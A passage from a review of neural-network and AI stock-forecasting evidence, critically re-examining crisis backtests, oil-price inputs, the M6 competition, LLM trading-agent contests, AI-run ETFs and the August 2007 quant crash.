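Wang and colleagues trained the other 21 networks on data that included the previous recession, keeping the amount of training data the same. They report in the introduction that this helped 22 of 42 models. Their table lists 21 comparisons, and 11 of them improved, which is the same proportion. If the recession data made no difference, about half would improve by chance.

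Many of the changes were also small. The GRU's squared error changed by less than 5% in five of the seven recessions. Random starting values alone changed the squared error of Sitaula and Opitz's best single-layer LSTM by about 2%, so a difference of a few per cent between two single runs may be due to chance.

The result also depended on which recession came before. The added data helped all three networks in 1973–75 and none of them in 1980. Wang and colleagues point out that the networks tested on 1980 had learned from the recession that followed the 1973 oil embargo, whereas tight monetary policy caused the 1980 recession. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier test on industry portfolios, in which no fixed length of history was best in every recession. But the added data also reduced the error in expansions for 16 of the 21 networks, so much of the benefit did not come from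 recognising a recession.

Wang and colleagues also trained a second set of 42 networks with the risk-free interest rate as an extra input, but this did not reliably help either. The paper's introduction reports better accuracy for 25 of the 42 models, but that matches the count for the investor's fee. Only 17 improved when measured by squared error.

### An energy fund that seemed easier to forecast in a crisis

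More recent work reports that a network's advantage grew under stress. Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem (2026), in *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets*, forecast the next day's return on six exchange-traded funds. They include SPY, which tracks the S&P 500, XLE, which holds US oil and gas companies, and TAN, which holds solar companies. A linear model forecasts each fund's return from the recent returns of all six, and an LSTM then tries to forecast the linear model's error from its last five errors:

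forecast = linear forecast + LSTM's forecast of the linear model's error

The recommended version gives extreme days less influence on the linear coefficients. The test covers 999 trading days up to November 2023, including 104 days of the COVID crisis. On those 104 days, the root mean squared error for XLE was 0.0527 with an ordinary linear model and 0.0284 with the combined system.

Since (0.0284/0.0527)² is 0.29, the system removed 71% of the squared error. Gnandi and colleagues did not include a zero forecast, but their other results suggest what its error would have been. A GRU and a support vector regression, two quite different methods, had errors of 0.0517 and 0.0506. The three scores are probably so similar because none of the methods predicted much and XLE's daily volatility was about 5%. In that case, the system's return R² was around 70%, and it would have predicted the direction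 correctly on about four days in five.

The gains extend beyond one fund and beyond the crisis. On SPY, the system's squared error was 58% lower than the linear model's over the whole test. If the linear model was about as accurate as a zero forecast and returns were normally distributed, buying SPY whenever the system forecast a rise and shorting it whenever the system forecast a fall would have produced a Sharpe ratio of about 12 before costs. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin put the realistic limit on daily R² below 1% and found that foundation models beat a zero forecast in only 16 combinations of model and task. An R² of 1% would have lowered XLE's error from 0.0527 to 0.0524.

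A gain this large is reason to check whether the inputs were known when the forecast was made. As described, they were, because the equations use only errors up to the previous day, and Gnandi and colleagues state that they re-estimated the system recursively without future information.

The results are harder to reconcile with that description. Over the whole test, the two linear models had almost the same error on XLE, 0.0255 for the ordinary one and 0.0252 for the one that discounts extreme days. The errors they passed to the LSTM must also have been similar, since both consisted mostly of the return that neither had predicted. Yet adding an LSTM lowered the ordinary model's error to 0.0233 and the other's to 0.0167. A mistake in one version of the program could explain the difference, such as a one-row shift that gave the LSTM the error it was supposed to forecast. This is a guess, and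 inspecting the code would settle it.

At least one table contains mistakes. It gives Diebold–Mariano statistics comparing the system with its rivals, and two of the rivals have identical rows for all six funds. A second pair of rivals also has identical rows.

Only the COVID period supports the claim that the system's gains over the linear model grow under stress. Averaged over the six funds, the system's error was 41.7% below the linear model's during the COVID crisis, 28.3% below it during the energy shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and 29.3% below it in normal periods. XLE's gain was larger in the Ukraine shock than in normal periods (30.6% compared with 23.6%), but TAN's was smaller (25.3% compared with 32.3%). The four named periods also overlap, since they total 1,180 days in a 999-day test.

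### Calm and volatile days on four stocks

Researchers can also divide a test by volatility instead of by named crises. Saeed, Jamil and Ullah (2026) did so in *HQNN-CL* for Microsoft, Teradata, Tata Consultancy Services and Systems Limited, a Pakistani technology company. They compared a GRU with a network that combines a bidirectional LSTM and a simulated quantum circuit. The circuit uses more layers when a hidden Markov model classifies the market as volatile.

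The text lists the errors in pairs without labeling which model each number belongs to. If the models' overall ranking on each stock also holds within the regimes, the new network's error comes first in every pair. On Microsoft, the new network did worse than the GRU overall, with an error of 6.831 against 6.813, and the larger number comes first in each pair. On the other three stocks, the new network did better overall, and the smaller number comes first.

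| Error in units of price | Calm, new network | Calm, GRU | Volatile, new network | Volatile, GRU | GRU's increase from calm to volatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5.658 | 5.634 | 10.381 | 10.371 | 84% |
| Systems Limited | 2.085 | 2.102 | 4.325 | 4.359 | 107% |
| Teradata | 0.669 | 0.670 | 1.203 | 1.205 | 80% |
| Tata Consultancy Services | 46.594 | 46.849 | 57.065 | 57.339 | 22% |

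Saeed and colleagues' network had the higher error on Microsoft in both calm and volatile regimes, although they write that it consistently had the lower error in both. Its largest gain was 0.8%, on Systems Limited, where the error more than doubled from calm to volatile days. The network is designed to help when volatility rises, but this gain was no larger on volatile days (0.78%) than on calm ones (0.81%).

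A test without the adaptive circuit gives no better support. According to the paper's text, fixing the number of layers raised the error on all four stocks, but in its table the error fell by 0.23% on Microsoft and did not change on Tata Consultancy Services.

The comparison has no persistence forecast, so the doubling of error on volatile days can't show whether either network got worse. All the networks forecast a return and apply it to the latest price. The eight models' errors on Microsoft were between 6.81 and 7.00, which is consistent with most of them staying close to persistence. The gap between calm and volatile days may also be exaggerated. The paper's label for each day depends partly on the return being forecast, so days with large moves tend to be labelled volatile.

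### Networks with commodity prices as inputs

None of the networks discussed so far used oil prices as an input. Past oil prices could improve forecasts where stocks react late to them, and training the same network with and without them would test this directly.

In *The Interpretability of LSTM Models for Predicting Oil Company Stocks*, Firouzjaee and Khalilian (2022) used LSTM models to forecast the share prices of four oil companies. The basic model received each share's past opening, high, low and closing prices, and another version also received the price of West Texas Intermediate, the US benchmark crude oil. They trained the models on data from August 2009 to July 2020 and tested them on the following year.

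| | Squared error without oil | Squared error with oil | Percentage error without oil | Percentage error with oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 0.0037 | 0.0263 | 0.0834 | 0.0832 |
| Cairn Energy | 78.6 | 146.4 | 0.430 | 0.354 |
| Schlumberger | 0.0010 | 0.0096 | 0.0257 | 0.0283 |
| Total | 0.0000003 | 0.0003 | 0.0258 | 0.0262 |

Taken at face value, oil made the forecasts worse for every company, and about a thousand times worse for Total. But the squared errors do not seem to measure what their name suggests. The reported root mean squared error is almost always 15.8 times the reported average absolute error, whereas for normally distributed errors the ratio is 1.25. The number 15.8 is the square root of 250, roughly the number of trading days in the test. That ratio would appear if the program added up the errors before squaring them:

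reported squared error = (sum of errors)²/250

When errors are averaged with their signs, misses above and below the true price cancel out, and the score reflects only the network's average bias. A network could be wrong by 10% every day and still score close to zero if it was too high about as often as it was too low.

The percentage errors do not follow this pattern. Adding oil lowered them for BP and Cairn Energy but raised them for Schlumberger and Total. If the figures are fractions, the network missed BP's price by about 8% on an average day, several times the share's usual daily move, so with or without oil it was probably less accurate than persistence. Firouzjaee and Khalilian conclude that correlated inputs did not improve the LSTM. Their experiment gives no evidence against this, but it is too flawed to rule out a small benefit. It also begins after the crash of early 2020, so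 it tests the network on a recovery, not a shock.

*Impact of COVID-19 on Forecasting Stock Prices* (2020) used stock indices to forecast oil prices early in the pandemic. A plain bidirectional LSTM had errors of 0.041 and 0.031 on two measures. Adding wavelets, three stock indices and the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases reduced these to 0.021 and 0.017. Because these additions were made together, and wavelet smoothing can lower measured errors without improving skill, the improvement cannot be credited to the link between oil and stocks.

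In a larger test, Rovirosa and Schmolze (2026), in *Inspectable Neural Markov Models for Non-Stationary Time Series*, forecast returns on ten US bank stocks from 68 inputs, including interest rates, the VIX and the prices of crude oil, gold and copper. The test period is the last 15% of the data, roughly spring 2020 to December 2023, so it includes the 2022 energy shock but not the COVID crash.

The network divides possible returns into 55 ranges and gives each a probability. If all ranges were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1.82%. The best version gave the range that occurred a typical probability of 1.86% one day ahead, and did no better than equal probabilities at three and five days. Even the one-day gain may come from forecasting volatility, because small returns are more likely in calm markets. The gain reflects all the inputs together, so oil's contribution is unknown.

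Evidence from Nepal, which imports its oil, also suggests that oil prices play a small role in stock forecasts. *Modeling the Dynamic Relationship Between Brent Crude Oil Prices and the Nepal Stock Exchange* (Khadka, Arjel and colleagues, 2026) used decision-tree methods instead of neural networks, and its inputs included oil returns from the previous one to five trading days. The forecasts depended mostly on the index's own momentum and recent volatility, and oil contributed little.

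In a separate linear test, past oil returns did help to predict the Nepalese index when the test included four days of them (p = 0.039). But Khadka and colleagues tried every length from one to ten days, and only this one passed the 5% threshold. With one day, the p-value was 0.82. They interpret the result as a gradual spread of oil news through the market, but one success in ten attempts is weak support. Their data also contain only about 180 matched days a year, so four "days" can span a calendar week or more.

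### The shocks of 2022, 2025 and 2026

The 2022 energy shock came in the same year as a rapid rise in interest rates. *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026) reports tests on 2022 and 2023 separately. One network was trained on 50 stocks with data up to the end of 2020, tuned on 2021 and tested on the falling market of 2022. A second network, trained a year later, was tested on the recovery of 2023. Annual tests like these keep the results of a crisis year from being averaged with those of other years, but they don't separate the effects of energy prices from those of interest rates.

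The tariff shock of April 2025 was much shorter. After the United States announced new tariffs on 2 April, the S&P 500 lost about 10% in two days, or an estimated $6.6 trillion across global stock markets, according to *Quantifying USA tariffs effect* (2025). So brief a shock can distort a whole year's score. Suppose an index has a daily standard deviation of 1% on 248 days and falls 5% on each of two others. Those two days supply 50 of the 298 squared percentage points in persistence's total error. A network that forecast −0.5% on both days for unrelated reasons, and zero on all others, would have a return R² of

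2 × (5² − 4.5²)/298 = 3.2%

That is more than any realistic daily signal could produce, and it would come from two lucky days.

The largest recent oil shock began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Strait of Hormuz closed within days. About a fifth of the oil the world consumes had passed through the strait, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, reached about $126 a barrel on 30 April, according to *Agentic AI Orchestration of Heterogeneous Economic Models for Rapid, Multi-scenario Analysis* (2026).

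One neural network trained on earlier events did respond to this shock. *A convolutional framework for detecting event-driven dynamics in energy price series* (2026) applies a fixed classifier to six energy prices from February to July 2026. After the war began, the classifier's labels for all six shifted towards the geopolitical pattern it had learned. It uses windows of 80 past prices to identify the kind of event behind them, so it can recognise a shock under way but does not forecast the next move. Its accuracy on the new events is unknown because they have no independent labels.

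Some of the stock tests cover the latest shocks but average the errors from those days with errors from ordinary days. Sitaula and Opitz's test on the S&P 500, in which persistence ranked first, includes both 2022 and the tariff shock. The test by Saeed and colleagues runs from about mid-2024 to mid-2026, and the one on Nepal's index from about late 2023 to June 2026, so both include the tariff and Hormuz shocks. Researchers would need to compare each model's errors with those of persistence during the weeks of each shock to learn whether it hurt the models.

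Even then, the number of crises would remain small. The stock tests cover ten: the seven recessions and the shocks of 2022, 2025 and 2026. As with oil shocks, testing more networks or more stocks does not add crises. In the recession study, 15 of the 21 networks had larger errors, which amounts to five recessions out of seven. If each recession were equally likely to raise or lower the error, five or more out of seven would raise it by chance 23% of the time. With all ten crises, at least nine would have to raise the error to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level.

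## Live competitions and fund records

Researchers who test a model on past data already know how each crisis ended, and that knowledge can leak into the model through its inputs or design. In a live test, nobody knows the outcome when a team submits its forecasts or a fund places its trades. Future prices therefore can't leak into the model, and a team can't train 30 networks, wait for the results and enter only the best one. Readers can still single out the winner afterwards, so they have to account for the number of entrants when they judge its score. Live records also tend to be short, entrants often keep their models secret, and failed funds drop out of the lists that investors see.

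### The M6 competition

The M6 competition ran from March 2022 to February 2023, before the current foundation models existed. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and results. Teams competed for $300,000 in prizes by forecasting and investing in 100 assets: 50 stocks from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds. They could submit new forecasts and a new portfolio every four weeks, twelve times in all, and if a team sent nothing, its previous submission stayed in force. Of the 226 teams, 163 took part from the first round and could win the main prizes.

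The teams did not forecast prices. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return over the next four weeks would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100 returns, the second fifth, and so on up to the highest. The organisers scored each forecast by

score = 1/5 × sum over the five groups of (forecast cumulative probability − cumulative outcome)²

The cumulative probability for a group is the chance that the asset lands in that group or a lower one. The cumulative outcome is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Lower forecast scores are better. The benchmark forecast gave every group a 20% chance, which always produces an average score of 0.16 over the 100 assets. Investments were scored by their return divided by its standard deviation, and the benchmark was an equal investment in all 100 assets.

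Of the 163 teams, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 (28.8%) beat the investment benchmark and 11 beat both. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about 11 teams would be expected to beat both (38 × 47/163). Among the 138 teams that submitted forecasts of their own, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04. Makridakis and colleagues also report an R² of 0.099 between teams' ranks in the two tasks, which would mean a correlation of about 0.3, so there may be a weak link.

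### Skill at forecasting volatility

Some of the forecasting skill was probably real. Three teams beat the benchmark in all twelve rounds. If every team had an even chance in each round, the probability that at least one of the 163 would do this would be about 4%.

But a team could beat the benchmark without knowing which assets would rise. Volatile assets land in the highest and lowest fifths more often than calm ones. Suppose half of the assets are volatile and half are calm, with these probabilities:

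| | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile asset | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Calm asset | 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

A team that knew only this would score 0.155, or 3% better than the benchmark. The best teams in M6 beat the benchmark by less than 2.5%.

*Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (Staněk, 2024) describes the overall winner's network, a small one with 81 inputs, mostly calculated from past prices, and trained on 1,000 stocks and funds. It placed fourth in forecasting with a score of 0.15689, 1.9% better than the benchmark. Staněk attributes this result entirely to predicting volatility. When the network gave an asset a higher chance of landing in the highest fifth of returns, it usually gave it a higher chance of landing in the lowest fifth too. None of Staněk's attempts to turn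 the forecasts into a profitable portfolio passed a backtest.

An entry representing the options market came seventh, according to *Worldwide Forecasting Contest Supports Efficient Market Hypothethis* (2023), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy. This result fits Staněk's explanation, since option prices reflect how far traders expect a stock to move but give little information about the direction.

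The organisers of the M6 competition asked teams for only brief descriptions of their methods, to avoid deterring professional investors. Among the top fifth of forecasting teams, 14 described machine-learning methods and 12 described traditional time-series methods. Among the top fifth of investing teams, 10 described machine-learning methods and 14 described traditional ones. Makridakis and colleagues did not count neural networks separately, so the M6 results can't be used to rank them against simpler methods.

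### How much of the investment result was luck

Catlin (2025) won the investment challenge using AutoTS, an open-source package with a large collection of forecasting methods, as described in *Adaptive forecasting in dynamic markets*. The highest Sharpe ratio in the contest was 2.58, with a risk-free rate of zero. A Sharpe ratio measured over a single year has a standard error of about 1, so the best of 163 independent teams without skill would typically reach about 2.7. The real teams held overlapping portfolios, which lowers the 2.7 figure somewhat.

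Staněk (2024) tested the role of luck more formally in *M6 Investment Challenge*. The usual test of whether all teams had the same expected Sharpe ratio was useless here because it detected a difference in every simulation with 163 equally skilled teams. After Staněk corrected the test, the p-value for the actual contest was 0.926, so there was no evidence that any team was better than another, though one year is too short to rule out modest differences in skill.

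*Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) compared the M6 teams with market indices and with 3,000 randomly chosen portfolios. It also calculated what an investor would have earned by following the previous round's ten best or ten worst teams.

| | Final value of $100 |
|---|---|
| Equal investment in all 100 assets | $100.50 |
| S&P 500 | $95.56 |
| Average team | $97.60 |
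| Random portfolios, purchases only | $100.67 |
| Random portfolios, purchases and short sales | $99.59 |
| Previous round's ten best teams | $87.46 |
| Previous round's ten worst teams | $106.95 |

Picking recent winners lost money, although eleven rounds are too few to show that recent losers are the better choice. Schneider and colleagues found statistically significant returns for five of the 163 teams after adjusting for movements in the S&P 500, and four of them were negative. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results. A joint test rejected the hypothesis that every team's adjusted return was zero, but consistent losers can cause that result as easily as consistent winners.

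The prize list on the University of Nicosia's *M6 Conference* page also shows little persistence. Catlin finished in the top three for investment in only one of the four quarters, and only one team did so twice. If the quarterly rankings were random, at least one team would repeat about a quarter of the time. Mashlakov, who came second in the second quarter, admits in *Never Have I Ever ... Won M6 competition?* to starting with "close-to-zero knowledge of financial markets".

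The contest also rewarded tactics that a sensible investor would avoid. Staněk chose whether to buy or sell short partly based on the leaderboard. A team that is behind has a better chance of catching up if it bets against the other teams, even if the bet loses money on average. In the eighth round, Staněk sold all 100 assets short, and the equal-weighted benchmark happened to fall by about 7%. In simulations, this approach tripled the chance of finishing first but had a negative expected return.

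Makridakis and colleagues still argue that accurate forecasts can improve investments. They used a risk model to rebuild the portfolios of the ten best forecasting teams, and the average ratio of return to risk rose from 0.23 to 0.87. However, the median rose only from 0.37 to 0.50, and they chose the ten teams after the results were known.

M6 began less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and continued through the rapid interest-rate rises of 2022. It covers an outside shock and a possible regime shift, but it has no scores from before these events to show whether either made forecasts worse. Thirty-nine teams submitted only once, at the start, while 26 submitted in every round, and the number of submissions had little correlation with performance. This is the closest the contest comes to testing outdated forecasts, but it is only weak evidence that they did little harm, because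 volatile assets often stay volatile for months and some teams had submitted the benchmark. The contest cannot show the effect of thin trading, because its assets were mostly large and actively traded.

### Later contests between language models

More recent live contests have tested agents, programs in which a language model gathers information and decides what to trade. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes two of them. In LiveTradeBench, 21 language models traded for 50 days. Agent Market Arena combined four agent designs with five language models, and the design mattered more than the model.

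Fifty days are far too few to identify a skilled trader. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over that period is about 2.2, so the best of 21 independent traders without skill would typically have one of about 4.

Agents can read the news, which might help with outside shocks. In a contest that began on 19 November 2025, several agents each received $10,000 in simulated money and made hourly decisions about US stocks. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even models with good financial knowledge often missed critical events. Knowing the news may not be enough. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which people saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page before betting on the S&P 500. They got the direction right only 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of them lost money.

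To measure how much news helps during a shock, researchers would need to run the same agent with and without access to news. *LiveMACE* (2026) describes a roughly similar contest, in which versions of one basic agent have different tools, memory or guidance. The agents trade US shares and cryptocurrencies every four hours with simulated money. Simulated orders do not move prices, so the results of such contests leave out one of the main costs of thin trading.

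### Funds that use AI to choose stocks

Funds trade with real money, but their records are harder to interpret. CXO Advisory listed ten exchange-traded funds that used AI to choose assets, with data up to October 2025. Two of them, which traded farming and metals securities, closed in 2024. Averaging only the remaining eight would introduce survivorship bias by leaving out the two failures. Two older funds on the list hired an AI-oriented adviser in 2022, so their earlier returns came from a different strategy.

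The best-known of these funds is the Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ). According to Pensions & Investments' *AIEQ* fact sheet, the fund follows an index that uses up to ten years of historical data and more than a million news articles and other sources. It charges 0.75% a year and had $122 million in assets in July 2026.

The fund returned 23.9% over the five years to 30 July 2026 and 49.4% over the last three of those years, according to Trackinsight. It must therefore have lost about 17% in the first two years, when the S&P 500 rose about 4% before dividends. In 2022 alone, the fund fell about 32% and the index fell about 18% including dividends.

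The fund also did badly in a rising market. It had lost 1.65% for the year to date while the S&P 500 had gained 15.98%, according to Wccftech's *The AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ) Simply Refuses To Include NVIDIA*, an undated article apparently from 2024. The fund did not own Nvidia at the time, whose rise accounted for a large part of the index's gain that year.

Returns in 2026 varied widely between funds. NerdWallet's *The Best AI ETFs and How to Start Investing* gives these returns from the start of the year to 1 October:

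| Fund | Return in 2026 |
|---|---|
| QRAFT AI-Enhanced U.S. Large Cap Momentum | 26.1% |
| VanEck Social Sentiment | 18.4% |
| WisdomTree U.S. AI Enhanced Value | 11.1% |
| WisdomTree International AI Enhanced Value | 10.4% |
| AIEQ | 9.0% |
| StockSnips AI-Powered Sentiment US All Cap | 7.3% |

These figures do not show whether AI helped, because the funds follow different styles. A momentum fund buys stocks that have recently risen and a value fund buys cheap ones, so each should be compared with an index of its own style. NerdWallet's table, part of a guide to the best performers, omits two of the eight funds that CXO Advisory listed as still trading.

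Even with the right index, a few years of returns are weak evidence. If a fund truly trails its index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 8 points, it takes 64 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2.

AIEQ may have lost money in 2022 because a regime shift made its model outdated, or because it held growth stocks, which rising interest rates hurt especially badly. US exchange-traded funds generally publish their holdings every day, so researchers could compare each holding with similar stocks that the fund did not buy. If the chosen stocks did no worse than similar ones, the fund's tilt toward growth stocks would be the likelier cause. The holdings alone would not show how the model had changed or whether it had reacted too late to outside news.

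Unlike most simulated profits, a fund's return includes the cost of thin trading. Zhang and Zhang estimate this cost at 0.1% to 0.2% for typical small US companies, based on one week in October 2025. But a fund's total return does not separate this cost from the effect of poor forecasts.

### How crowded selling creates a shock

Funds with similar models can also create a shock by selling at the same time. The classic case is the week of 6 August 2007, when quantitative hedge funds, which choose stocks by statistical rules, suffered unprecedented losses. Some lost 5% to 30% in a month, according to LeCompte. These losses are not evidence about neural networks, because little is public about the funds' models and researchers studied the episode by simulating much simpler trading rules.

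Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, perhaps because lenders demanded more collateral. Suppose a second fund has $100 million of investors' money and borrows to hold the same positions as the first, with $400 million of stocks bought and another $400 million sold short. As the first fund closes its positions, the stocks both had bought fall by 1% and those both had sold short rise by 1%. The second fund loses $8 million, or 8% of its investors' money.

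The fund's positions total $800 million, but it now has $92 million in capital. To return to the original ratio of eight to one, it must reduce its positions to $736 million by selling $28 million of the stocks it owns and buying back $36 million of those it sold short. These trades push prices further in the same direction and cause losses at a third fund. The market index may barely move, because the purchases largely offset the sales.

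Under a risk model based on calmer times, such losses would seem almost impossible. Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's finance chief, who described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns were normally distributed and the estimated volatility were right, nobody would expect to see even one.

In a later paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to trace the events more closely. Their simulations suggest that there was one wave of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and another from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, market makers also withdrew some of their money.

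The episode therefore combined an outside shock with a loss of liquidity. A stock's price history would not have shown which funds held it or how much they had borrowed. Whether the episode was also a regime shift depends on the strategy. Khandani and Lo found that a simulated market-making strategy lost money that week but was profitable before and after, so its pattern had not disappeared. Portfolios based on company valuations, however, showed signs of disruption from July until the end of the year. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades directly, and LeCompte notes that they call the evidence for a chain of forced sales largely circumstantial.

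Trades based on neural networks could become crowded in the same way if the networks learn similar patterns from the same data. The LSTM that Fischer and Krauss tested mostly bought recent losers and sold short recent winners, as many simpler strategies do. Agents that share a language model may overlap even more. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* cites a finding that ten such agents had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters, implying an average correlation of about 0.7 between their errors. Whether this overlap leads to forced selling depends on how much money follows the forecasts, how much of it is borrowed and how easily the stocks trade.
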